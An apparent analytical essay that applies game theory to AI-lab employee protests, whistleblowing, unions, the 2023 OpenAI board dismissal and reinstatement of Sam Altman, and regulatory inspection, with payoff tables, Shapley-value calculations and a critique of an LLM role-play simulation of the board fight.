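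*k* ≤ *b*/(*b* + *c*).

If *b* is 1 and *c* is 4, the right-hand side is 0.2, so staff will sign only if a fifth of them is enough for the protest to succeed. If half were needed, nobody would sign, even though they would all gain if they all signed. A rival's standing job offer might cut *c*, the loss from failure, to 0.25. That would raise the right-hand side to 0.8, and staff would then sign even if the protest needed four-fifths of them.

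The *b* in the rule has to be something that only signers get, such as self-respect or the good opinion of colleagues. If management restores the tests, everyone who wanted them benefits, including those who didn't sign. One name among hundreds rarely decides the result, so an engineer who cares only about the tests would do better to let others take the risk. Organisers who talk only about how much the tests matter may therefore be appealing to the wrong motive.

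### What an open letter does

The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies and mass advertising help people coordinate by creating common knowledge. Someone who sees a popular broadcast also knows that millions of others are seeing it. An open letter works similarly, because anyone who reads the list of names knows that colleagues and managers can read it too.

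Morris and Shin use the same idea to explain why markets react strongly when a central banker states the obvious. Traders learn little about the economy but a lot about what other traders will now believe. Publicity can also backfire, because a letter with 12 names makes it common knowledge that few people were willing to sign. Organisers therefore have good reason to collect names privately before publishing.

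In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. They urged the leaders of both companies to keep refusing to let the US military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). The letter also accused officials of trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would yield. The employees then made much the same point as Chwe, writing, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

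The Decoder reported early counts of nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google. The total later approached 1,000. Granovetter's model predicts this kind of growth when early signers bring in more cautious people, although some later signers may just have heard about the letter late.

The February letter didn't keep the companies out of military work. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, and Amodei called its approach "safety theater" (Fortune, 2026). In April, more than 560 Google employees, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers from DeepMind, asked their chief executive to refuse all classified military work. Google was reportedly close to a deal to use its Gemini model for such work at the time (ICTbusiness, *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*). The February letter may still have affected the terms, but outsiders can't easily check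 this.

Google's staff had more success in 2018, when thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published ethical principles for AI. In the exit and voice model, one possible explanation for the difference is that military contracts have become worth more to Google relative to the staff who object to them. Another is competition, because in 2026 each company had to consider that its rival might take any work it refused. Each company's leaders needed to know what the other's leaders would do, but the letter showed them only what its staff thought.

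### Signing what the employer supports

In July 2026, staff at several labs asked the US government, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They did not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list saved on the day of publication by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*).

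Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first evening in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn.

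We can learn little about employees' leverage from these numbers. An engineer whose chief executive has signed the same letter risks almost nothing by signing. If *c* is 0.01 and *b* is 1, the engineer should sign under the rule above even if 99% of colleagues would have to join. The same engineer might be unwilling to give up a day's pay for the cause. Anthropic's higher rate could mean that its staff were more worried, felt safer signing, or in some cases felt they were expected to. Management also had nothing to concede, because the letter asked for something from the government.

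The letter is better evidence about what staff believe, because many of the signers own shares that may gain from faster progress, yet they asked for a way to slow it. But each lab loses less under a rule that binds every lab than it would by slowing down alone, so the signers would give up less than it seems.

The wording also involved a trade-off, because a blunter letter would have revealed more about each person who signed it but attracted fewer signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, criticised phrases such as "may need the option to buy time" for understating the danger. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger language but thought the letter had got about as much support as its message allowed.

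A week after the letter came out, the US congressman Josh Gottheimer backed it and called for mandatory rules (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). By early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress was considering three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models, and the White House had given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The letter may have helped, but politicians would have reacted anyway to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had disclosed only a week before the letter came out. Testing and blocking individual models is also different from controlling the pace of the whole industry.

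### Speaking out alone

One whistleblower with the right document can be enough to make a threat work, without the support of a fifth of the workforce, but that person faces any retaliation alone.

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing staff to sign a lifelong *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the terms (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

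That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks that worried the signers were not yet illegal. OpenAI said it was removing the harshest terms, and it set up an anonymous hotline for staff (Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*).

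A law against retaliation can reduce what an employee expects to lose by speaking out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer has $2 million in shares and sees a 50% chance of losing them by speaking out. The expected loss is $1 million, so the engineer speaks out only if doing so seems worth more than that. If a court would restore the money in 80% of cases, the expected loss falls to $200,000. If the engineer could prove retaliation only 20% of the time, the expected loss would still be $800,000.

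In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in such a position can prove retaliation, and that other staff notice this.

In a dispute with one employee, a lab's threat to punish whistleblowing is often empty, because punishment can't make the information secret again and may bring more bad publicity. This fits OpenAI's retreat over Kokotajlo's shares. But a lab has thousands of other employees watching how it responds. If the lab loses 1 by punishing one employee and would have lost 0.1 from each disclosure this prevents, punishment is worthwhile once it prevents more than ten disclosures.

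In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It reportedly checked their personal phones and found they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI's explanation was that the three had broken company policy on handling sensitive information, and it denied that their safety concerns were the reason. All three deny having passed anything confidential to outsiders. Twenty House Democrats asked Altman on 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them (Constantin).

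Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed the White House accord, which included a promise to work with outside evaluators. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by people who support AI whistleblowers, says Korbak had been a point of contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach. Outsiders can't yet tell whose account is right. But staff who believe the researchers will think it riskier to talk to evaluators, whatever OpenAI intended. That also matters for restraint between labs, because Fudenberg and Koh's remedy for hidden progress is an evaluator embedded in the company, who will miss a great deal if staff are afraid to talk.

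A lab has legitimate secrets, including the models themselves, and a law that protected every disclosure would also protect a leak to a rival or a foreign government. Legislators therefore usually limit which employees are protected and where they can report concerns. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on another team who found the same danger could be left unprotected. Congress was considering federal protections in August 2026.

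### What could weaken staff

Shares affect both conditions in the exit and voice model. As the argument about superstakeholders suggests, staff who own part of the company lose money when it slows down, so they may not want the tests back. Shares that staff have not yet earned also lower *E*, because people who leave give them up. A rival that wants someone enough can make up the loss, and a stock market listing lets staff sell the shares they have already earned before they leave. Anthropic's listing could therefore make its longest-serving employees harder for the company to ignore.

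People who quit also lose their influence inside the company. Hirschman worried that those who cared most about quality would leave first, and that the people least likely to complain would remain. In the dispute over unilateral pauses, the position Alexander attacks also holds that safety-minded employees should quit, whatever their role and even if their lab is more careful than its rivals. Alexander thinks such resignations would weaken the careful labs when they are most needed. Mowshowitz replies that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works.

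Whether someone should quit depends partly on who would replace them. Suppose a safety researcher's work lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.3 percentage points, and a less committed replacement would lower it by 0.1. Quitting then adds 0.2 points of risk. If a public resignation has a one-in-50 chance of prompting reforms that cut the risk by five points, the resignation would remove 0.1 points on average, so the researcher should stay. If the replacement would lower the risk by 0.25 points instead, quitting would add only 0.05 points, and the researcher should quit.

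A researcher who believes that staying always does more good than leaving cannot credibly threaten to quit, and if management knows this, it can ignore the researcher's objections. A researcher who is easy to replace has a better case for quitting, but management has less reason to care. Researchers have the most leverage when they are hard to replace and still willing to leave.

Recent resignations have mostly changed the rules on what employees may say. Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind because she thought its military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated killing. She then published the company's employment agreement, which bars researchers for life from criticising DeepMind. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company is now considering changing that clause for existing staff too. Kokotajlo's refusal also led to better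 contract terms. There is little sign in either case that the lab changed what it built or whom it sold to.

Automation may weaken staff more than any of this. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. The newsletter Obsolete argues that AI researchers are now among the most powerful workers in the world and are working hard to make themselves unnecessary. In the model, *L* falls as AI takes over their work, and once it drops below 1, management stops listening even to people with excellent job offers. The decline may not be smooth, because while AI still needs people to direct and check it, each of them may be responsible for more of the lab's output than before, so losing them would hurt the lab more.

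If staff expect *L* to fall, they have a reason to use their leverage soon. They should also prefer concessions that are hard to take back, such as rights written into a contract or a law. A management that restores a testing period this year because it needs its researchers can cancel the next one once it no longer needs them.

### Unions and conditional pledges

A union is one way to get such rights. Staff at Google DeepMind in the UK voted to unionise in May 2026, a first for a leading AI lab. Talks about voluntary recognition failed, and on 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to order a formal ballot that would bind the company. A union official said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while DeepMind said it had acted in good faith (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026),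 citing WIRED).

The organisers want staff to be able to refuse work on ethical grounds, such as work on technology that automates killing. Steinhorn reports that about 1,200 people in London could be covered. DeepMind's human resources team is so worried about losing staff that the company has had no layoffs in years, which suggests *L* is high.

A secret ballot also removes much of the coordination problem. Employees don't have to guess how many colleagues will join them, because voting for the losing side does them almost no harm (*c* is close to zero in the rule above). The problem returns if the union later calls a strike, because people who strike with too few colleagues can lose pay and perhaps their careers. An advantage of striking over resigning is that staff return to work afterwards, so they keep their influence inside the lab. Liguori thinks that AI companies could not withstand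 a strike, because their systems need constant maintenance.

The law may limit what a union can win. DeepMind argues that staff can negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts the company accepts. Similarly, American employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions but generally not over business strategy. Supervisors in the United States have no protected right to unionise, and companies can permanently replace workers who strike over pay. Many AI researchers there also hold visas that depend on their jobs, which raises *c* for them in any protest.

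Staff could sign a pledge to resign if the lab crosses a stated line, with the pledge taking effect only once, say, 30% of them have signed. A trusted outsider could keep the names secret until then. Signing would carry almost no risk if too few people joined, so even cautious staff could sign early, and management would learn the names only when there were too many to dismiss.

Signers might still break the pledge once the lab crossed the line. Each would have to give up a salary and perhaps millions of dollars in shares, and a court is unlikely to force anyone to quit. Those with job offers elsewhere might leave. The rest would look at how many colleagues were actually leaving, which is the problem the pledge was meant to solve. Management could also approach the line without clearly crossing it, and the signers most reluctant to resign would have the strongest reason to decide that it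 hadn't been crossed.

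## Why did OpenAI's board lose in November 2023?

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. The board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but it could not enforce its decision against the staff and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

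Much more evidence is available now than in 2023. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and Microsoft, and the trial in spring 2026 made sworn testimony and private messages public. This evidence may be biased. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 of the exhibits, reported that Musk's side selected many to support his claims. Witnesses also had money at stake. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in November 2023, testified that he still had a financial interest in the company and that it was probably paying his legal fees (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

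### From dismissal to reinstatement

The board had six members: Altman, Sutskever, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but he thought it impossible until several directors left and most of those remaining were not friendly to Altman. At the independent directors' request, he then used a disappearing email to send them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He kept the discussions secret from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop them.

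On Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. On Friday, she warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned he had been fired. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that the four had voted unanimously to remove him. They told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board. He left the company within hours, as did its head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a few other researchers.

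On Saturday morning, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Altman that he had an idea. By that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them on Monday. That weekend, OpenAI's directors also spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy with the idea but that none of the other directors opposed it. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

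On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night, California time, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft (Robison (2023)). He soon offered a job at Microsoft to any OpenAI employee who wanted to leave.

OpenAI's staff published their letter on Monday 20 November, writing that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary (Fortune, 2023). Counts from that week differ because people kept signing, but the widely reported totals were about 738 to 747 of some 770 employees, or more than 95%. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

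On Tuesday, Altman discussed possible new directors with Microsoft executives by text while Shear talked to the existing board. That night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat.

### What each side controlled

The board could hire and fire the chief executive, and investors had no seat on it. It had few milder ways to discipline Altman.

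Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion to OpenAI but had delivered only a fraction of it, and OpenAI trained and ran all its models in Microsoft's data centres. *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023) pointed out that Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, could threaten to cut off both the remaining money and the computing power. The board might have doubted this threat, because carrying it out would also have damaged Microsoft's own investment and products. An offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff was easier to believe, because it would protect Microsoft if OpenAI fell apart.

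Microsoft's 2019 investment also gave it the right to approve certain major decisions at OpenAI, including any merger, according to an internal OpenAI memo from June of that year. If that right still applied in 2023, Microsoft could probably have blocked a merger with Anthropic. The board's main alternative to giving in may therefore have required approval from Microsoft, the company that was pressuring it.

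OpenAI needed its employees' skills, and the employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors were about to buy their shares (technically rights to a share of future profit) at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft swallows OpenAI’s core team* estimated that key employees held stakes worth $10 million or more. Kahn reported that the investors were threatening to pull out, which gave employees a reason to want Altman back whatever they thought of him.

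### Solving the dispute backwards

The dispute can be modelled as a sequence of moves. The board either keeps Altman or dismisses him. After a dismissal, Microsoft decides whether to offer the staff jobs. The board then either takes Altman back or holds firm. If it holds firm, the staff either stay or leave. The payoffs below are invented, but their ranking follows the testimony where there is any.

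| Ending | Board | Staff | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board keeps Altman | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Board dismisses him, then takes him back | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Board holds firm, staff stay | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Board holds firm, staff leave with no offer from Microsoft | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Board holds firm, staff leave for Microsoft | 0 | 7 | 6 |

If Microsoft makes no offer, staff get 4 from staying and 2 from leaving, so they stay. The board foresees this and holds firm, which gives it 6. If Microsoft makes an offer, staff get 7 from leaving. Holding firm would then give the board 0, so it takes Altman back and gets 2. Microsoft gets 9 if it makes the offer and 5 if it doesn't, so it makes the offer.

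Microsoft's offer has to be credible too. Nadella said in a deposition that hiring the staff was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join Microsoft's competitors. In the table, Microsoft gets 6 if it hires staff who are leaving and 0 if they go elsewhere, so it would honor the offer. Microsoft put the cost of taking on OpenAI's staff at about $25 billion, which it never had to pay because the board gave in. Siegler, quoting The Information, traces the figure to a text from OpenAI's chief operating officer, who put the cost at $29 billion with Sutskever's stake included.

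Toner described the effect similarly at the trial, testifying that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Toner had an interest in blaming outside pressure for the board's defeat, but Nadella's account of his motives fits the same model. He said, "We wanted to hang on to the band", and testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining a rival (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

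The model simplifies the effect of Microsoft's offer. Many employees had told Altman and Brockman on Friday, two days before Nadella's announcement, that they would resign. Even without the offer, some would probably have followed Altman to a start-up. Because the offer covered everyone, it also made signing safer for employees who didn't know how many colleagues would sign.

### Was the staff's threat a bluff?

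Several current and former employees later told Business Insider that they had never wanted to work for Microsoft and used the letter to get Altman back. Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft* describes their threat as a bluff, and DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) adds that they saw Microsoft as bureaucratic and were afraid of losing money. Both articles rely on the same Business Insider report.

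The threat to join Microsoft could be credible even if staff disliked the idea. In the table, they prefer Altman's return (9) to joining Microsoft (7), but they would still leave if the board held firm, because staying without Altman is worth only 4. The threat's credibility depends on what staff would have done if the board had refused, and nobody found out. A typical employee had been granted about $2 million in equity over four years. If Microsoft had not matched that, leaving might have been worth only 3, in which case most people would have stayed.

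If the board thought the staff would leave with probability *q*, holding firm was worth 6(1 − *q*) on average and giving in was worth 2, so it should have given in if *q* was above two-thirds. The letter did not commit anyone to resign, so it could not have raised *q* that far by itself. Microsoft's preparations and the staff's financial interest in Altman's return made the threat easier to believe.

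### The fight as a coalition game

Backward induction applies when players move in sequence, but from Saturday to Tuesday the three sides were negotiating at once. Cooperative game theory leaves out the order of moves and starts from what each possible group of players, or *coalition*, could achieve without the others.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, each party alone can produce nothing. The board and staff can produce 30, because they would have the company and its people but lack money and computing power. The board and Microsoft can produce 10, since they would have a company without researchers. The staff and Microsoft can produce 80 by rebuilding most of OpenAI inside Microsoft. All three together can produce 100.

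In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the 100. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the amount it adds to the total. A player's *Shapley value* is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

| Order of joining | Board adds | Staff add | Microsoft adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board, staff, Microsoft | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Board, Microsoft, staff | 0 | 90 | 10 |
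| Staff, board, Microsoft | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Staff, Microsoft, board | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Microsoft, board, staff | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Microsoft, staff, board | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Average | 13.3 | 48.3 | 38.3 |

In the first row, for example, the board starts with nothing, the staff raise the total from 0 to 30, and Microsoft raises it from 30 to 100. Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, players who contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and a player's share in two games combined is the sum of its shares in each.

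If the staff and Microsoft could not rebuild the firm, together they would produce 0 instead of 80. The board would then add 100 instead of 20 whenever it joined last. Its credits over the six orders would be 0, 0, 30, 100, 10 and 100, which average 40. The board would have the largest share, with 35 going to the staff and 25 to Microsoft.

The board's Shapley value falls by one point for every three points that the staff and Microsoft can produce without it, because the board joins last in a third of the orders. The board's control of the company lost much of its value once the staff could continue their work elsewhere. Microsoft was well placed to help them do so because it had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella testified that not all of the technology would have disappeared if OpenAI had imploded.

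The $25 billion would have gone from Microsoft to the staff, so it would have changed how they divided their joint value of 80 without directly reducing the total. Delay, lost customers and staff who refused to move would have reduced the total.

A merger with Anthropic would have strengthened the board's position. If the board could have got 15 from a merger without the staff or Microsoft, and the board and Microsoft together could have got at least 15, the board's Shapley value would have risen from 13.3 to 19.2, still less than half of the 40 it would have had if the staff and Microsoft could not rebuild the company.

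The Shapley value is an average of what players contribute, so it doesn't predict what they will agree to. Another idea, the *core*, is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by breaking away. Since the staff and Microsoft can get 80 by themselves, any division in the core gives them at least 80 together and the board at most 20. If they could produce nothing without the board, the board could get anything up to 100 in the core.

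The old board did get some concessions in the settlement: D'Angelo stayed, Altman did not regain his seat until 2024, and Taylor was to oversee an investigation into the dismissal. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors formally appointed the new ones. But Microsoft's executives had already reviewed the candidates. Its chief technology officer gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and another candidate because of their ties to competitors (GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*).

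Microsoft's influence also had limits. Its president, Brad Smith, called appointing Summers too risky, but Summers still joined the board. Nadella said the board could have ignored his suggestions. A small but positive share for the board fits this outcome, but so would many other sets of numbers. The calculation also assumes the players can transfer value to each other, which is true of money but not of a director's concern about safe AI.

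### Did the board misjudge the game?

In the sequential model, a board that foresaw everything would not have dismissed Altman, because its payoff is 3 if it keeps him and 2 if it dismisses him and then takes him back. The simplest explanation for the dismissal is that the directors did not expect the reaction. If so, the staff's response would have surprised them, and they would have been poorly prepared for Microsoft's.

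Sutskever's testimony supports this. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal, and he called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He had waited at least a year for a board majority and counted the votes correctly, but he does not seem to have thought as carefully about what would happen outside the boardroom. The board gave its interim chief executive less than a day to prepare and its main funder almost no warning.

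Secrecy explains part of this. The more people the directors consulted, the more likely Altman was to find out and stop them. But the directors most needed to predict how employees and Microsoft would react, and keeping the plan secret from both prevented the directors from learning how strong the opposition would be.

Dismissing Altman may have been a reasonable gamble even though it failed. If the board believed that the staff and Microsoft would force it to back down with probability *p*, a dismissal was worth 6(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 6 − 4*p*, which is better than 3 as long as *p* is below 75%. On these payoffs, a board that put the risk at 50% would have been right to go ahead, although it could have improved its chances by preparing better. Sutskever's testimony suggests that he thought the risk was much lower, but he could speak only for himself.

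### Did it accept the company's collapse?

Perhaps the directors understood the danger but feared it less than others assumed. After the dismissal, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever confirmed under oath that Toner replied it would be consistent. If the whole board had agreed with Toner, a threat to destroy the company would have had little effect. In the table, raising the board's payoff for losing the staff from 0 to 3 would be enough to make the board hold firm.

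The view that destroying the company would serve the mission could explain why the board held out over the weekend, when Altman and the executives were already pressing it to reverse course. It can't explain why the board lost, because the board gave in. Sutskever never shared the view. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be right, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

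Microsoft's offer may have made it easier for staff to leave and also made their departure worse for the non-profit's mission. A director worried about reckless development might have accepted OpenAI's collapse if its researchers had scattered, but if they all moved to Microsoft, they would continue the same work with no non-profit board above them. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors when they considered how best to serve the mission (Luciano-Adams).

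Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed the staff letter for a similar reason. She told the jury she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety (SarkariForms). Her signature therefore added to the pressure on the board, even though she partly shared its concerns.

How much the dispute concerned safety is contested. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, reads Sutskever's testimony as confirming that the fight was mostly about ordinary business issues. In his memo, Sutskever largely accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, but he also accused him of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe artificial general intelligence. McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about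 to rise (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). A board that cannot rely on its chief executive's word will struggle to oversee safety, so complaints about Altman's honesty are hard to separate from complaints about safety. But the episode is a poor test of what happens when a board tries to stop a particular dangerous release.

### Would more evidence have saved it?

The board published one vague sentence and kept the 52-page memo to itself. If this secrecy is why it lost, staff and investors who saw the evidence should have been more willing to support it.

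There is good evidence that the board's silence hurt its case. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation and suspected jealousy or poor communication, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, says the board failed to persuade executives and employees. Meanwhile, McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". When people could show strong evidence but don't, others reasonably suspect that they have none. The directors may have stayed silent to protect the people who had helped them, but the staff had no way of knowing that.

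It is less clear that the memo would have won over the staff. Most of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked several of her claims with the people involved. Murati knew this evidence as well as anyone, yet on 20 November she wrote publicly that "OpenAI is nothing without its people" (Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*). For Campbell, stronger evidence against Altman would not have removed the fear of a move to Microsoft or saved the share sale.

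To keep the staff, disclosure would have had to cut their payoff in the table from following Altman to Microsoft from 7 to below 4, or raise their payoff from staying to above 7. A damning memo might have done that for some of them. The board could also have shown the evidence privately to a few senior researchers and to Nadella before the vote. That would have risked a leak, which was Sutskever's reason for secrecy.

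### Did the directors change their minds?

Sutskever voted on Friday to dismiss Altman and by Monday wanted Altman back. He may have come to trust Altman again, or he may still have distrusted him but feared the consequences of holding firm. We would expect him to withdraw his accusations in the first case and to explain his reversal by the danger to the company in the second.

He gave the second kind of explanation at the trial, saying he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI and calling his support for reinstatement "a Hail Mary". In his deposition he expressed regret for relying on second-hand knowledge, but said he had not since learned facts that changed his view of a disputed episode involving a safety review. He also said he had not been worried about losing his own shares, worth roughly $4 billion according to the figures in the chief operating officer's text, but this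 claim cannot be checked.

Sutskever's reversal mattered, but it could not have decided the vote, because four directors remained after Altman and Brockman left and the other three could still outvote him. Toner and McCauley showed little sign of trusting Altman again, since both testified against him in 2026. Toner also said in December 2023 that a company lawyer had pressured her with what she considered an intimidation tactic (Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). The remaining directors appear to have kept their opinion of Altman but given in because the consequences of acting on it had become worse.

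The evidence therefore best supports a combination of causes. The directors misjudged how the staff would react and gave them little reason to change sides. Microsoft's offer then made a mass departure more likely and more damaging to the board's mission. The testimony can't establish how much each factor contributed, because nobody can observe what would have happened without Microsoft's offer or with the memo made public.

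### A simulation of the boardroom fight

A year after Altman's return, the game and simulation company Fable presented a "war game" of the dispute (Takahashi, in *Can Sam Altman win the OpenAI board fight*). In *Wargames* (2024), Johnson, Saatchi, Maas and colleagues describe how language models played the leading figures over five simulated days in a virtual San Francisco. Each was told either to take control of OpenAI or to finish in the best possible position. They took turns to gather information, make calls and form alliances, and the researchers could feed them news during the game. Another language model read the logs and named the winner.

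Altman returned in 4 of 20 runs, so Johnson and colleagues concluded that the real outcome was unlikely. In one of the other runs, the judge named Dario Amodei the winner because he recruited OpenAI's staff to Anthropic while the others fought over who would be chief executive.

Twenty runs are too few to give a precise rate even for the simulation, since four successes are consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. More runs would narrow that range but would not show whether the models behaved like the people they were playing. Johnson and colleagues did not check this against other disputes with known outcomes. They acknowledge that long runs produced invented facts and contradictory behaviour, and that the models handled time poorly. Their paper dates the events to November 2024 in one place and September 2023 in another.

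A more serious problem is that the agents were told to win control or finish in the best position, while some of the real people had other goals. Campbell signed the letter to keep colleagues out of Microsoft, and Toner was reportedly willing to see the company destroyed. The agents also represented prominent individuals, whereas much of the pressure on the real board came from hundreds of employees acting together. In the two-company race experiment, describing an executive differently greatly changed how language models played, so different instructions might have brought Altman back in most of the runs or in none.

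A more useful experiment, which Johnson and colleagues do not report, would compare two sets of runs that differ only in whether Microsoft offers to hire the staff. A large difference between the two sets would show that the offer mattered within the simulation, even if the models were poor copies of the real people.

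## How do regulators get labs to comply when they cannot see everything?

OpenAI's directors oversaw the company from the inside and still failed to enforce a decision about it. A regulator usually knows less than a board and can't watch everything a lab does, but it can inspect the lab and fine it. A government can also press a lab through the contracts it offers. The lab decides whether to obey based on how likely it thinks an inspection is, and the regulator decides whether to inspect based on how likely it thinks a violation is.

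### The inspection game

Suppose a safety rule costs a lab 10 to follow, and the fine for breaking it is 50. A violation harms the public by 30, which the regulator counts as its own loss. An inspection costs the regulator 2, and catching a violation is worth 20 to it because it can then undo 20 of the harm. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. The table lists the lab's payoff first.

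| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Lab complies | −10, −2 | −10, 0 |
| Lab violates | −50, −12 | 0, −30 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the lab always complied, the regulator would stop inspecting, and the lab would then start violating. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. If the regulator inspects with probability *q*, a violation costs the lab 50*q* on average and compliance costs it 10, so the lab is indifferent when *q* is 0.2. If the lab violates with probability *v*, an inspection brings the regulator 20*v* on average and costs 2, so the regulator is indifferent when *v* is 0.1.

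Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. If the legislature doubles the fine to 100, the regulator inspects only 10% of the time, and the lab still violates 10% of the time. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in 1989. At first, the larger fine would deter the lab, because the regulator would still be inspecting 20% of the time. But the inspectors would then find nothing, and the regulator would cut back until the lab could gain from violating again.

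To reduce violations in this game, the legislature has to change the regulator's payoffs. If an inspection cost 1 instead of 2, the lab would violate only 5% of the time. If the cost stayed at 2 but inspectors missed half of all violations, the lab would violate 20% of the time, and the regulator would have to inspect 40% of the time to keep the lab indifferent between complying and violating.

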